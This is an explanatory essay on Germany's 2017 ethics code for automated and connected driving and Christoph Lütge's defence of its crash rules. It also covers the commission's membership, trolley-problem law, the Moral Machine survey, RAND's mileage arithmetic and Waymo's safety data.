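# Christoph Lütge's account of Germany's ethics code for automated driving

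## What is the German ethics code, and what was Lütge's part in it?

The German ethics code for automated and connected driving is a set of 20 rules covering the conditions on which the state may license self-driving vehicles, how manufacturers program them, and who is accountable for harm they cause. A commission of 14 experts wrote the code for the Federal Ministry of Transport and Digital Infrastructure (BMVI), which published it in June 2017. Christoph Lütge, a business ethicist at the Technical University of Munich (TUM), was one of the 14. He explained the commission's reasoning in interviews and, three months after the code was published, in a journal article. He has continued to work with the code since, partly with co-authors. The commission as a body gave its reasons only in its report, so Lütge's account is one member's.

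### Automation levels and crash software

Engineers sort driving automation into levels. At Level 2, the driver keeps full control and assistance systems warn or help. At Level 3, the system steers, brakes and accelerates by itself in certain situations, and the driver may stop watching the road but must take over when the system signals. At Level 4, the vehicle does all the driving within defined conditions, such as certain roads and speeds. At Level 5, it does all the driving everywhere.

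The names of the levels can be confusing because German and English sources use them differently. The law firm Gleiss Lutz explains that German law calls Level 3 "highly automated" and Level 4 "fully automated", while the international scale of the engineering association SAE calls Level 3 "conditional" automation and Level 4 "high" automation. The translators of the commission's report used the international names in its introduction, so "highly automated" there means Level 4. The commission concentrated on Levels 4 and 5, which were not yet on the market.

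A car's behaviour in a crash has to be settled beforehand because automated vehicles will still have some crashes. In its report, titled in English *Ethics Commission Automated and Connected Driving* (BMVI, 2017), the commission wrote that better sensors might one day produce vehicles that never crash, but not with present technology, and not in traffic where many different vehicles share the road without exchanging data. A human driver reacts to a crash on the spot, whereas an automated vehicle brakes or steers according to software that engineers wrote long before. A manufacturer can't leave the matter open, because software without any special instruction for a crash will still send the car in one direction or another.

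The commission illustrated this with a car on a hillside road and several children playing in front of it. A driver could choose in that moment between going over the cliff and risking the children's lives. With an automated car, the programmer makes that choice, or a machine that has learned its own behaviour does. The commission admitted that such examples went beyond the technology of the time, because no vehicle had enough information to predict reliably who would be harmed.

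Philosophers discuss choices of this kind as the trolley problem. A runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can throw a switch that sends it onto a side track, where it will kill one. The question is whether the bystander may, or even must, throw the switch. German lawyers were writing about such cases earlier, and the commission cited a 1951 article by the criminal lawyer Hans Welzel. The commission used the term "dilemma situation" for a case in which every option open to the vehicle does serious harm.

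### The commission

Alexander Dobrindt, then transport minister, appointed the commission in July 2016, and it first met on 30 September. He asked it for ethical guidelines on automated driving and on "connected" driving, in which vehicles exchange data with each other and with road infrastructure. Udo Di Fabio, a law professor in Bonn and former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court, chaired the commission.

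Lawyers were the largest group. Besides Di Fabio there were Eric Hilgendorf, a criminal lawyer from Würzburg; Dirk Heckmann, a specialist in internet and security law from Passau; and Kay Nehm, a former Federal Public Prosecutor. Manfred Broy brought expertise in software, and Henning Kagermann was president of acatech, the German academy of engineering. Armin Grunwald ran the office that assesses new technology for the German parliament. Lütge and Matthias Lutz-Bachmann of Frankfurt came from philosophy, and Anton Losinger was auxiliary bishop of Augsburg. Klaus Müller headed the federation of consumer organisations, and August Markl headed the motoring club ADAC. The two members from the car industry were Renata Jungo Brüngger, who was responsible for integrity and legal affairs on Daimler's board of management, and Ulrich Eichhorn, who led research and development at Volkswagen. The English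 version of the report omits consumer protection from its list of the members' fields, but the German original includes it. The federal government later annexed the German version to a paper for parliament (Bundesregierung, 2017).

The commission divided its work among five groups, which covered unavoidable harm (chaired by Hilgendorf), data (Heckmann), the interaction of humans and machines (Grunwald), ethical questions beyond road traffic (Lutz-Bachmann), and responsibility for software and infrastructure (Kagermann). Lütge chaired none of them, and the BMVI report names only the groups' chairs, so it does not show which rules he helped to draft.

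The full commission held five meetings at the ministry in Berlin. At a separate session in January 2017, it questioned nine outside experts, including the philosopher Julian Nida-Rümelin, who spoke on dilemma situations; Peter Dabrock, chairman of the German National Ethics Council; and a managing director of the car industry's association. The members also took test drives in experimental vehicles from several manufacturers. Dobrindt and Di Fabio presented the final report on 20 June 2017, according to acatech's *BMVI Ethics Commission publishes automated driving guidelines* (2017). This was less than nine months after the first meeting.

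### The 20 rules

The commission numbered its rules straight through, without headings. By subject they fall into six groups:

- Safety and licensing (Rules 1, 2, 3 and 5). The first purpose of automated driving is to make the roads safer. The state must license and monitor it, and may license it only if it promises less harm than human driving, a condition that the code calls a positive balance of risks. Engineers should design vehicles so that critical situations do not arise in the first place.
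- Unavoidable crashes (Rules 7, 8 and 9). Human life comes before animals and property. Real choices between one life and another do not lend themselves to standard programming. Personal features such as age, gender, and physical or mental constitution may not decide whom a vehicle hits. Rule 9 also prohibits offsetting victims, which means treating the death of one person as justified because it saves others. It leaves room for general programming, meaning rules that engineers set in advance to reduce the number of people hurt, before anyone knows who they will be.
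- Responsibility (Rules 10, 11 and 12). Accountability shifts from the motorist to manufacturers, operators and the public bodies that decide on infrastructure, policy and law. Manufacturers must go on improving systems that they have already delivered. The public has a right to information, and an independent body should review the guidance for programming.
- Data and connectivity (Rules 13, 14 and 15). Central control of all vehicles is ethically questionable unless it can safely rule out total surveillance. Vehicle keepers and users decide what happens to their data. Automated driving is acceptable only if attacks on its computer systems would not lastingly destroy people's confidence in road transport.
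- Human control (Rules 4, 6, 16, 17, 19 and 20). A legal duty to use fully automated vehicles is questionable. It must be clear at any time whether the human or the system is in charge, abrupt handovers to the driver should practically never occur, and in an emergency the vehicle must reach a safe condition without human help. Learner drivers should practise with the technology.
- Learning systems (Rule 18). Software that goes on learning while the vehicle is in use must meet the safety requirements and bring a gain in safety.

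The commission's rules are not binding. The law firm Bird & Bird, in *Ethics Committee of German Federal Ministry of Transport and Infrastructure publishes guidance*, described them as recommendations to industry, though it thought German courts might look to them in liability cases. The firm also wrote that manufacturers "shall" program their systems to reduce the number of people hurt, which is stronger than the commission's wording in Rule 9 that such programming "may be justifiable".

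Engineers gave the code a mixed reception. In *Ethik-Kommission zum automatisierten Fahren legt Richtlinien vor*, a collection of expert comments from the Science Media Center, Karsten Lemmer of the German Aerospace Center called the report a very good framework for legal and social debate. Hermann Winner, a professor of vehicle engineering in Darmstadt, found hardly any concrete guidelines for programming in it, citing Rule 8 as an example. He also thought that bodies with different expertise should have dealt with the matters in Rules 15 to 20. Winner has a point, since most of the rules describe a goal and leave the method to others. Rule 7, which ranks people above property, comes closest to an instruction that a programmer could write into software.

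### Lütge and the 2017 article

Lütge studied philosophy and business informatics and in 2010 became the first holder of TUM's Peter Löscher Chair of Business Ethics. His research was about competition and how it can promote responsible conduct by companies. According to a profile in Porsche's engineering magazine, he had only a casual acquaintance with artificial intelligence until 2016, when he first rode in a highly automated car, on a test stretch of the A9 motorway between Munich and Ingolstadt. The driver had ten seconds to take over after a warning signal, and Lütge wondered what the car would do if the driver did nothing.

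Lütge calls his general approach order ethics. "Order" here means the framework of formal and informal rules within which people and firms act. The approach belongs to the social contract tradition, which justifies rules by asking whether the people living under them could agree to them. In his book *Order Ethics or Moral Surplus* (2015), Lütge examined the theories of John Rawls, Jürgen Habermas and several other political philosophers. He argued that each relies on a "moral surplus", some virtue or outlook that citizens must share if their society is to hold together. He considered this surplus either unnecessary or unstable, because people abandon it once they have incentives to act against it. He made a partial exception only for Ken Binmore's idea of empathy. Lütge instead based social order on mutual advantage, arguing that rules last when the people living under them gain from them.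 In business, this approach emphasizes rules common to all competitors, since a firm that behaves well on its own may lose to one that does not.

It is hard to establish how much of this went into the code. The code's language of human dignity and the protection of the individual comes more from German constitutional law than from theories of mutual advantage, and Lütge's article on the code cites none of his books.

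That article, Lütge's *The German Ethics Code for Automated and Connected Driving* (2017), appeared in *Philosophy & Technology* on 24 September 2017, on pages 547 to 558. Lütge, a former member of the commission, aimed to present the main ethical topics of the guidelines "and the discussions that lay behind them". The journal labelled the piece a commentary. It received the manuscript on 24 August and accepted it on 29 August, a very short time for outside review, although TUM's publication database lists the article as peer reviewed. The database also files it under "Contribution to Practice" and marks it as "commissioned by government agency", a label that may refer to the commission's work rather than the article. The piece is best read as an insider's explanation of the guidelines.

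Lütge mostly cites work on crashes and responsibility. He cites Patrick Lin on why ethics matters for autonomous cars, and two articles by Noah Goodall on whether and how to program ethical decisions into them. He also cites Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan's study of the "social dilemma" of such cars, Alexander Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin's analysis of responsibility for crashes, and Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller's argument for a mandatory ethics setting. Seven of the 16 entries in his reference list also appear in the commission's bibliography. Those that don't include Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock's study of how many miles autonomous vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they are reliable.

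### Did the code come before the law?

Dobrindt liked to present the code as the world's first of its kind, TUM noted in its interview with Lütge, *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*. Lütge is more careful, acknowledging in the abstract that several countries had already passed regulations, mostly for road safety. But he writes that there had been "few, if any" cases of a broader ethics code that preceded regulation and came from a broadly composed committee of independent experts.

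The dates of the German legislation do not fit this very well. The Bundestag's *Protokoll der 101. Sitzung* (2017) records a committee hearing on 20 March 2017 about a government bill to amend the Road Traffic Act for automated driving. The reinsurer Gen Re reported that the Bundestag passed the bill on 30 March and that the Bundesrat, the chamber of the state governments, approved it on 12 May. The commission was still sitting at the time of both votes, and the amendment took effect on 21 June, one day after the commission presented its report.

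Hilgendorf described the new law in the *Kriminalpolitische Zeitschrift* (2017). Section 1a permits highly and fully automated driving functions if they are used as the manufacturer intended, so a system designed for motorways may not be used on country roads. The driver must be able to override the system at any time and remains the legal driver even while the system is steering. Under section 1b, drivers must take over without delay when the system signals them to, or when circumstances make it obvious that the conditions for its intended use no longer hold. Section 63a requires the time and position to be recorded whenever control switches between the driver and the system. Section 1c provides for an evaluation after the end of 2019.

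The Bundesrat complained in March that the bill largely ignored consumers' interests. Others objected that manufacturers would in effect write the law, since they define what counts as proper use. Gleiss Lutz replied that the manufacturer's definition gains legal force only when a public authority approves it. Hilgendorf also defended the amendment, but as a deliberately "small solution" that left the liability system almost unchanged and would need further legislation.

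Lütge's claim is therefore too broad. The legislature acted first on handovers between driver and vehicle, and the records that Rule 16 calls for resemble those that section 63a already required. The code did come before regulation on crash programming and vehicles without a driver, which the amendment did not cover. Germany did not regulate driverless operation until the 2021 Act, which Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, call the first national framework for Level 4 vehicles. The commission of "independent experts" reported that it worked independently and freely, but two of its members were executives of companies that would have to build cars by its rules.

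The German government took up the code quickly. It adopted an action plan on 23 August 2017, as reported in Bird & Bird's *German Government to adopt ethical rules for automated driving*, and sent it to parliament the next day. The plan listed seven measures. The government said it would keep traffic law under review, balance the need for vehicle data against drivers' right to control their own data, and have a neutral body keep a catalogue of traffic scenarios for developing general standards. It also promised to work on international standards and hold a public dialogue, and said nobody may force people to use automated driving systems.

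The most ambitious measure was a legal framework for programming "driving computers" that would make the code's principles for unavoidable crashes binding. The plan listed three of these principles: avoid such situations as far as possible, always put preventing injury to people before preventing damage to property, and never classify people by personal features. The list omits general programming and the ban on offsetting victims. The government promised further study and discussion of dilemma situations.

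## How does Lütge justify the rules for unavoidable crashes?

Lütge defends the two principles that the government left off its list, general programming and the ban on offsetting victims. Both come from Rule 9, and they are the hardest parts of the code to reconcile, because general programming lets engineers reduce the number of people hurt while the ban stops them from trading one life for several.

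### Rules 7, 8 and 9

When a crash is unavoidable, Rule 7 ranks people above animals and property, as far as the technology allows. In the BMVI report, the commission admitted that this ranking could go wrong, because property damage such as an oil spill from a road tanker or the collapse of a city's power grid could also hurt people. It adopted the rule anyway, preferring a feasible solution that would help in most cases to a better one that engineers could not yet build. Where no person is at risk, it wanted vehicles to spare highly developed animals over ordinary property, because animals can suffer.

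In Rule 8, the commission explained that choices between one life and another are poorly suited to standard programming because they depend on the particular situation, including unpredictable behaviour by the people in it. It also based this view on German law, under which a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but is not necessarily culpable. A court decides on culpability afterwards, knowing the circumstances.

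In *Coping with Moral Dilemmas in German Criminal Law Theory and Justice*, the criminal lawyer Schuster (2023) explains that German courts first ask whether an act was wrong, and then whether the person was to blame for it. Someone who kills to save their own life or a relative's commits a wrong, but the law may excuse them because they acted under pressure. Because programmers work under no such pressure, many German lawyers think the excuse would not cover them and that programmers could be prosecuted for manslaughter.

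The first three of Rule 9's four sentences deal in turn with personal features, offsetting victims and general programming. The fourth forbids people who take part in creating the risks of mobility from sacrificing people who do not.

### Age and the cliff road

In his interview with the Technical University of Munich, *Programmers should not decide who lives and who dies*, Lütge considered a car that must hit either a child or an older person. He said that the car should not choose by age, physical condition or sex, because human dignity is inviolable, and that nobody may program it with a rule like "If in doubt, hit the man with the walking frame". The interviewer objected that most drivers would probably make that choice. Lütge replied that a driver is a human being with a moral framework and the capacity to choose, whereas with automated cars people are deciding how to program a system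 for future scenarios.

That reply has the same basis as Rule 8. It explains why software shouldn't be modeled on a driver's choice, but it doesn't show that age is irrelevant, a claim Lütge bases on dignity alone.

He then gave the example of a car on a narrow road with a cliff face on the right and a sharp drop on the left. A child appears ahead, too close for the car to stop. Lütge said programmers may not decide to sacrifice the driver, so the car can only brake as effectively as possible. The commission's own hillside example, with several children on the road, led it to a more general worry. Even if the programmer made the ethically correct choice, someone else would be deciding about the driver's life, and the state might end up prescribing that choice. The commission also held that nobody may impose on a car's user a duty to die for others.

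This protection of the driver is hard to reconcile with the fourth sentence of Rule 9. The driver has helped to create the risk and the child may not have, yet the child bears the danger. The two are consistent only if "sacrificing" someone means redirecting a danger onto them. In that sense, a car that brakes and stays on its course does not sacrifice the child, but a car that swerved onto a pavement to save its passengers would sacrifice a pedestrian there. The commission didn't state this definition or say whether a child who runs into the road counts as involved.

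Schuster doubts that software has a neutral course to stay on, since it is unclear what "straight ahead" means on a bend. He sees arguments for and against giving passengers priority. Human drivers already protect themselves by instinct, so society would be no worse off if cars put passengers first, and buyers would avoid cars that might sacrifice them. But passengers benefit most from the technology, so it seems unfair for them to pass its remaining risks to outsiders.

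Lütge's advice to brake has support from Hölzer (2025), who takes a more technical approach and argues in *Enter Technico* that braking, not evasive action, should be the default in crash scenarios. He notes that philosophers have never agreed on why diverting a trolley should be permissible, and that Judith Jarvis Thomson, who made the problem famous, eventually gave up the view that a bystander may divert it.

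### The hijacked aircraft

When the interviewer asked whether a car should count its potential victims, Lütge said the commission had debated this at length and concluded that "one can justify a reduction in the number of casualties". The interviewer pointed out that this seemed to contradict a ruling by Germany's highest court on hijacked planes.

The law, which dated from January 2005, allowed the armed forces to shoot down an aircraft if someone meant to use it to kill people and nothing else could stop it. Parliament had passed it after the attacks of 11 September 2001 and a hijacking over Frankfurt in 2003. The Federal Constitutional Court declared the provision void in its *Judgment of 15 February 2006*. One reason was that the constitution does not allow the federal government to use military weapons in disaster relief. The other was that shooting down the plane would violate the human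 dignity of innocent passengers and crew, because the state would treat them as "mere objects" in an operation to save others.

The court rejected the defence of the law that people consent to being shot down when they board a plane, calling it an "entirely preposterous fiction". It also rejected the argument that the passengers were doomed anyway, because the constitution protects a life however little of it remains, and because nobody on the ground could be sure what would happen. The state must protect the people below, but only by means that the constitution permits. The judges had no such objection to shooting down a plane that carried only the attackers or nobody at all.

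Lütge saw "an important ethical difference" between the plane case and general programming. Nobody may decide to bring about an individual's death, and the people on the plane are real and identifiable. An engineer who programs a car to reduce casualties doesn't know who the victims will be and doesn't classify them beforehand.

The distinction is weaker than he suggests. The court struck down a general law rather than ruling on a particular flight, and when parliament passed that law, nobody knew who would be on a hijacked plane. The people who brought the case were frequent flyers. Lütge could answer that a minister would still have had to give the order against a known aircraft, whereas a car follows its program without further human decision. But the car's sensors would also detect a particular person before it steered, so not knowing the victims in advance cannot be the whole difference.

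### Equal risk and the vaccination analogy

The commission argued that software that minimizes the number of victims could respect human dignity if it reduced the risk to every road user equally. The programming would then have been in the interest even of those it later kills, because before the crash they stood to gain from it like everyone else. The commission compared this with compulsory vaccination. A vaccine harms a few people, and nobody knows beforehand who they will be, but it is still in everyone's interest to be vaccinated.

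Suppose that a car must hit either one person on one side or five people on the other, and will kill whomever it hits. Six people are equally likely to be in each of the six places. Each person's chance of dying in such a crash is 5/6 if the car is programmed to spare the one, and 1/6 if it is programmed to spare the five. Before learning where they will stand, all six would choose the second program purely out of self-interest.

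Now suppose that one of the six is a cyclist who always rides alone, while the other five always travel together. Sparing the five raises the cyclist's chance of death from 0 to 1 and lowers everyone else's from 1 to 0. The program still saves a net four lives, but the cyclist has no self-interested reason to accept it.

There are also cases in between. Suppose the cyclist is the lone person with probability *p*, and the others share the remaining chance equally. The cyclist then dies with probability *p* if the car spares the five and 1 − *p* if it spares the one, so sparing the five is safer for the cyclist when *p* is below one half. If *p* is 1/3, sparing the five instead of the one lowers the cyclist's risk from 2/3 to 1/3 and each other person's risk from 13/15 to 2/15. Everyone is better off, but not equally. If "in equal measure" means an equal reduction, this program would fail the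 commission's condition, which would be met only if *p* were 1/6.

This has the form of an argument from mutual advantage, which Lütge's order ethics relies on. The link to order ethics is an inference, since neither Lütge in the interview nor the commission in its report makes it. The argument also can't support Rule 9's ban on choosing victims by age, so that part of the rule still depends on dignity. Everyone who grows old was young first, so people choosing a rule for their whole lives might all prefer cars that spare the young.

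The cyclist's problem is realistic. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) reports Patrick Lin's argument that a fall in total deaths may be unethical if it comes at one group's expense, and gives the example of more cyclists dying while fewer people die in vehicles. Hölzer likewise warns that fewer crashes overall can hide a shift of risk from passengers to vulnerable road users.

A defender could reply that the cyclist may still be safer than in today's traffic, because automated cars would crash less often. That may be true, but a fair test compares a crash rule with other crash rules. If crashes became rare enough, almost any rule would pass a comparison with today's traffic, including one that always spared the young.

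Vaccination also differs from steering in that nobody aims a vaccine's side effects at anyone, whereas software that steers away from five people steers towards one. The commission's argument might also justify a policy of shooting down hijacked planes, which the court rejected. If the passengers would die anyway, such a policy would lower everyone's risk before anyone boarded.

### Can software reduce casualties without offsetting victims?

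The commission saw this danger and refused to conclude that it is permissible to sacrifice one person to save several. It classified every killing by an automated vehicle as a wrong. But it added that a different decision might be necessary if several lives were already in immediate danger and all that mattered was saving as many innocent people as possible. In that case, it seemed reasonable to demand the course of action that would kill the fewest people. The commission reported that it had not resolved this discussion satisfactorily or reached full consensus, and it recommended further studies. When Lütge said in the interview that "we came to the conclusion", he left out that disagreement.

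Together, these statements leave a narrow range of cases for general programming. Braking earlier endangers no one else, so it doesn't offset one victim against another. Steering at a bystander who was safe seems to violate the fourth sentence of Rule 9. The dispute is about cases where both groups are already in danger and the car can only choose which to hit, such as the six-person example, on which the commission could not agree. Schuster thinks the commission deliberately left the scope of the third sentence unclear.

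Many German lawyers would not allow even that much. They start from Hans Welzel's case of 1951, in which a switchman diverts a runaway freight train from a full passenger train onto a siding, where it kills a few workers. German law regards this as unlawful. Schuster gives three reasons:

- Every life has the same rank, and nobody can add lives up.
- Killing is worse than failing to save.
- The workers were safe where they stood, which gives them a stronger claim than passengers who could only hope for rescue.

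Applied to cars, these principles would make it illegal to program a swerve that saves many people and kills a pedestrian on the pavement.

Schuster accepts the principles but argues that two of them do not apply to programming. A programmer acts whichever way the car goes, so he never merely fails to save someone. And when he writes the software, nobody is yet standing in a safe place. On equal rank, Schuster follows Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, who hold that the victim is one of the people such programming was meant to protect, not only a tool of it. He compares the programming to the seat belt, which makes things worse in about 1% of accidents.

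This reply is a good answer to someone who was as likely to be saved as killed, but not to the cyclist who always rides alone. It also goes further than the code, because it could justify hitting the pedestrian on the pavement.

Paulo, Möck and Kirchmair (2024), in *The Use and Abuse of Moral Preferences*, object from the opposite side. They argue that, on the prevailing view in Germany, the law would let two people or groups die rather than permit the sacrifice of one to save the other, merely so that it remains "blameless". They consider this a serious harm to accept in something as ordinary as road traffic, and suggest that the state's duty to protect life may even require a choice. The 2006 judgment offers an answer, since the court held that the duty to protect some people does not entitle the state to treat others as objects. But that answer is harsh when both groups will otherwise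 die, as in the case of the doomed plane, and on this point Paulo and colleagues have the support of the commission members who wanted to save as many people as possible.

### How severity counts

Lütge added that the number of injuries is not all that matters, and that a car should not kill one person if it could merely graze several instead. The wording of Rule 9 does not require this, because it mentions only reducing "the number of personal injuries", and killing one person causes fewer injuries than grazing three. The explanation in the BMVI report does require it, because it treats death as worse than injury, and injury to people as worse than damage to property.

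This ranking settles the easy cases but gives programmers no way to compare a small chance of killing one person with the near certainty of crippling another. Lütge and his co-authors later approached that question through the ethics of risk. When the interviewer mentioned the thousands of scenarios between the extremes, Lütge proposed a neutral catalogue of them, like the one in the government's action plan, and said that the body keeping it could also test vehicles before they go on sale.

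Severity also depends on the victim. The same impact is more likely to kill a frail person than a strong one, so a car that minimised expected harm would tend to hit the strong. *Algorithmic decision-making in AVs* (2019) similarly notes that an algorithm may direct more risk at cyclists or riders who wear helmets, because they would suffer less. Rule 9 prohibits distinctions by physical constitution, which suggests that software may estimate harm from the speed and angle of impact but not from a person's build. The rule does not mention helmets, which Schuster also finds difficult because people without them need more protection, but giving it to them would reward carelessness.

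### The Moral Machine

The best-known challenge to Rule 9 came from the Moral Machine, an online survey in which visitors decide whom a self-driving car should kill. It was developed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and has been online since 2016. Visitors see 13 dilemmas, each with two possible outcomes. Awad and colleagues published the results in *Nature* in 2018, after collecting almost 40 million decisions in ten languages from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories.

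Paulo and colleagues list the main results. Each figure in the table is the difference between participants' probability of sparing the first kind of character and their probability of sparing the second, averaged over everything else in the scenes. The last column compares these results with the code.

| Preference | Difference | Position of the code |
|---|---|---|
| People over pets | 0.58 | Required (Rule 7) |
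| More lives over fewer | 0.51 | May be justifiable (Rule 9) |
| Young over old | 0.49 | Prohibited (Rule 9) |
| Law-abiding over law-breaking | 0.35 | Not mentioned |
| Higher over lower social status | 0.35 | Not named, but apparently a personal feature |
| Fit over unfit | 0.16 | Prohibited (Rule 9) |
| Women over men | 0.12 | Prohibited (Rule 9) |
| Pedestrians over passengers | 0.10 | No general ranking |
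| Staying in lane over swerving | 0.06 | Not mentioned |

Participants in a group of mainly East Asian countries gave much less weight to youth than participants elsewhere, and those in more unequal countries cared more about social status. Another study, *How does the method change what we measure*, used virtual reality as well as written questions and also found that people chose mainly by the number of people involved, then by age and gender. It warned that the conflict between these preferences and the commission's rules could affect public acceptance of automated driving.

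Lütge, Kochupillai and Poszler replied to the *Nature* article in 2020. They called the data impressive and philosophically useful but opposed Awad and colleagues' proposal to use them to develop principles for machines. They objected first to the method, in which participants sat at a computer and chose between two certain outcomes. Real crashes are uncertain and leave almost no time to think, and earlier research had found that people choose differently under time pressure. Few participants had any experience of automated cars.

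Their second objection was based on human rights. The European Convention on Human Rights protects everyone's life without discrimination, so a country could not allow cars to be programmed to always hit the old, or always hit children, even if most of its people wanted that. Without such programming, each person in a dilemma has an equal chance of surviving. They asked whether any law could justify cutting this chance from 50% to zero for one category of people.

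The third objection concerned tort law, which deals with compensation for harm. The three authors imagined a car that kills a child because its manufacturer programmed it, in line with local preferences, to spare the elderly. If the parents sue, the owner is probably not liable, because the owner had no influence on the car's choice, but the manufacturer probably is. A survey would not help the manufacturer, because courts decide for themselves what a "reasonable person" would do. The three authors cited a 2014 decision of the UK Supreme Court, which held that evidence of how actual people would have behaved is irrelevant.

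The human rights argument works well against choosing by age or gender, but it is harder to reconcile with general programming that always spares the larger group, which may be justifiable under Rule 9. Such programming also cuts the lone person's chance of being spared from 50% to zero. Lütge and his co-authors could answer that people who are alone are not a fixed category, but this again assumes that everyone is equally likely to end up alone.

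The experimenters have defended themselves against several critics. According to Paulo and colleagues, the experimenters wanted policymakers to at least know the public's preferences, even if policymakers did not follow them. One of the experimenters, Jean-François Bonnefon, later wrote that they never meant to settle by poll what cars should do. He saw nothing wrong with trusting experts like those on the German commission, but thought it unfortunate that citizens had no opportunity to state their preferences, especially when the experts disagreed. That is a fair point about Rule 9, since the commission failed to agree on saving the greater number, which the survey found to be among the strongest preferences.

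The public may be closer to the commission on age than the survey suggests. The psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray gave people a third option, to treat both sides equally. In their second study, with 843 Americans, 61.1% chose equal treatment of young and old, and 38.8% wanted to spare the young. When the choice was between more lives and fewer, 81.6% still wanted to save more. These answers come close to Rule 9, which forbids choosing by age but leaves open the possibility of considering how many people would be harmed.

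Awad and colleagues responded with unpublished data from their own site, where 585,531 participants could adjust their results with a slider. The strong preferences, including the one for the young, remained. Paulo and colleagues suspect that some participants did not want to contradict their earlier choices. They also point out that "equal treatment" is ambiguous, because it could mean ignoring personal features or choosing at random. If the choice were random, the larger group would die about half the time.

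## When does he think automated driving is acceptable, and who answers for it?

The crash rules matter only once a public authority has allowed automated vehicles on the road. Under the commission's Rule 2, it may do so only if the balance of risks is positive, meaning the vehicles cause less harm than human drivers. Under Rule 3, risks that engineers can't remove are no reason to keep the technology off the road as long as that balance is positive. Lütge said in the TUM interview that automated driving is ethically acceptable only if it "will cause less damage than a human being behind the wheel", which he expected to be possible in the near future.

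The condition compares totals, so a vehicle may cause some crashes that a human would have avoided, provided that it prevents more. In the BMVI report, the commission compared this with electronically controlled lifts, which people feared at first and which still malfunction occasionally, but are now among the safest means of mass transport. The condition also requires a forecast, because the state has to judge how safe a vehicle is likely to be before the public has used it. Rule 3 therefore also matters because it requires official monitoring as well as a licence, and monitoring can show that a forecast was wrong.

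### Permitted, required or compulsory

If automated driving is safer, one might conclude that the state may license it, that someone has an ethical duty to introduce it, or that the state may force people to use it. The commission accepted the first conclusion and nearly accepted the second. Under Rule 6, introducing more highly automated systems, especially ones that prevent collisions, "may be socially and ethically mandated" if they can prevent harm that now occurs. This fits Rule 2's aim of reducing harm until none is left, since holding back a system that saves lives leads to deaths it could have prevented.

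Under the same rule, a legal duty to use fully automated vehicles is ethically questionable if it makes people submit to technological imperatives. The commission argued that people who are free to use a technology must also be free not to use it, and it counted the enjoyment of driving among the things they would lose under such a duty. It also worried that people could be pressured without a law, for example through "pay as you drive" insurance, which only appears voluntary.

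The two halves of Rule 6 are compatible because they concern different people. Manufacturers and legislators introduce a system, while a duty to use it would fall on individual drivers. But the commission did not rule out compulsion altogether, since it wrote only that a general gain in safety could not "solely" justify it. A parliament that also had other reasons might still impose such a duty.

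### How many miles would prove it?

Lütge's 2017 article cites *Driving to Safety*, a study from the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that shows how hard it is to test his condition. Kalra and Paddock asked how far automated vehicles would have to drive to demonstrate that they are at least as safe as human drivers.

Let *R* be the probability that a vehicle completes any given mile without a fatal failure. The probability that it completes *n* miles without one is *R*ⁿ. If testers drive *n* miles and nobody dies, they can claim a reliability of at least *R* with confidence *C* = 1 − *R*ⁿ. The distance they need is therefore

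*n* = ln(1 − *C*) / ln(*R*).

American drivers were involved in 32,719 deaths in 2013, or 1.09 per 100 million miles, so *R* is 0.9999999891. At 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is about −3.0 and the bottom about −0.0000000109, which gives 275 million miles. Cars as deadly as the average American driver would have a 5% chance of driving that far without killing anyone. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

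This is a minimum, because it assumes that nobody dies. After a single death, the same method requires about 435 million miles. Estimating the death rate to within 20% requires data on about 96 deaths. At the human rate, those would occur over 8.8 billion miles, which the 100 cars would need 400 years to drive. The required distance also grows as the human drivers in the comparison get safer.

Injuries are easier to study because human drivers cause 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so a few million miles without an injury would be enough. Kalra and Paddock concluded that test drives alone can't provide the evidence about deaths before vehicles go on sale. They recommended developing other testing methods and regulation that changes as the evidence comes in. If Lütge's condition required statistical proof about deaths before licensing, no vehicle could meet it. It can work only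 if the state relies on other evidence at first, licenses a limited service, and then checks the results.

### What robotaxis have shown

Something like this has happened in the United States, where Waymo, owned by Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several cities. In a peer-reviewed study published in *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues compared 56.7 million miles driven by Waymo's driverless cars with human driving in the same areas, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault. According to Waymo's summary, crashes that injured pedestrians were 92% less frequent, those that injured cyclists or motorcyclists were 82% less frequent, and injury crashes at intersections were 96% less frequent.

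The company conducted that study itself. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body, has since submitted a separate comparison to a journal. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles by human drivers in the same urban areas. Companies had to report even trivial contacts during those years, whereas people often fail to report real crashes. The researchers therefore read the companies' descriptions and kept only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

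Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers. Its rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 3% higher in Austin, though the sample there was small. Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle in front 91% less often, and other vehicles ran into them from behind 40% less often.

Neither comparison shows whether driverless cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. None of the 64 crashes was fatal, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, at the rate in Teoh and colleagues' data. Average drivers would therefore have had about a one in three chance of having none. Waymo has since reported 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026, with 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had. It does not report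 deaths separately because it considers the mileage too small for a comparison. Its total therefore can't be compared with the RAND figure, which counts only miles without a death.

The injury figures also somewhat overstate the cars' safety, because many of the cars had nobody inside to be hurt. Almost half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS sample were empty. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, measured the effect across several companies. Injuries occurred in 28% of driverless crashes, against 66% of human ones, but the driverless share rose to 44% when Jang counted only occupied vehicles. Empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies to this kind of objection with its airbag figures, since airbags inflate whether or not anyone is in the car. Crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle were 82% less frequent.

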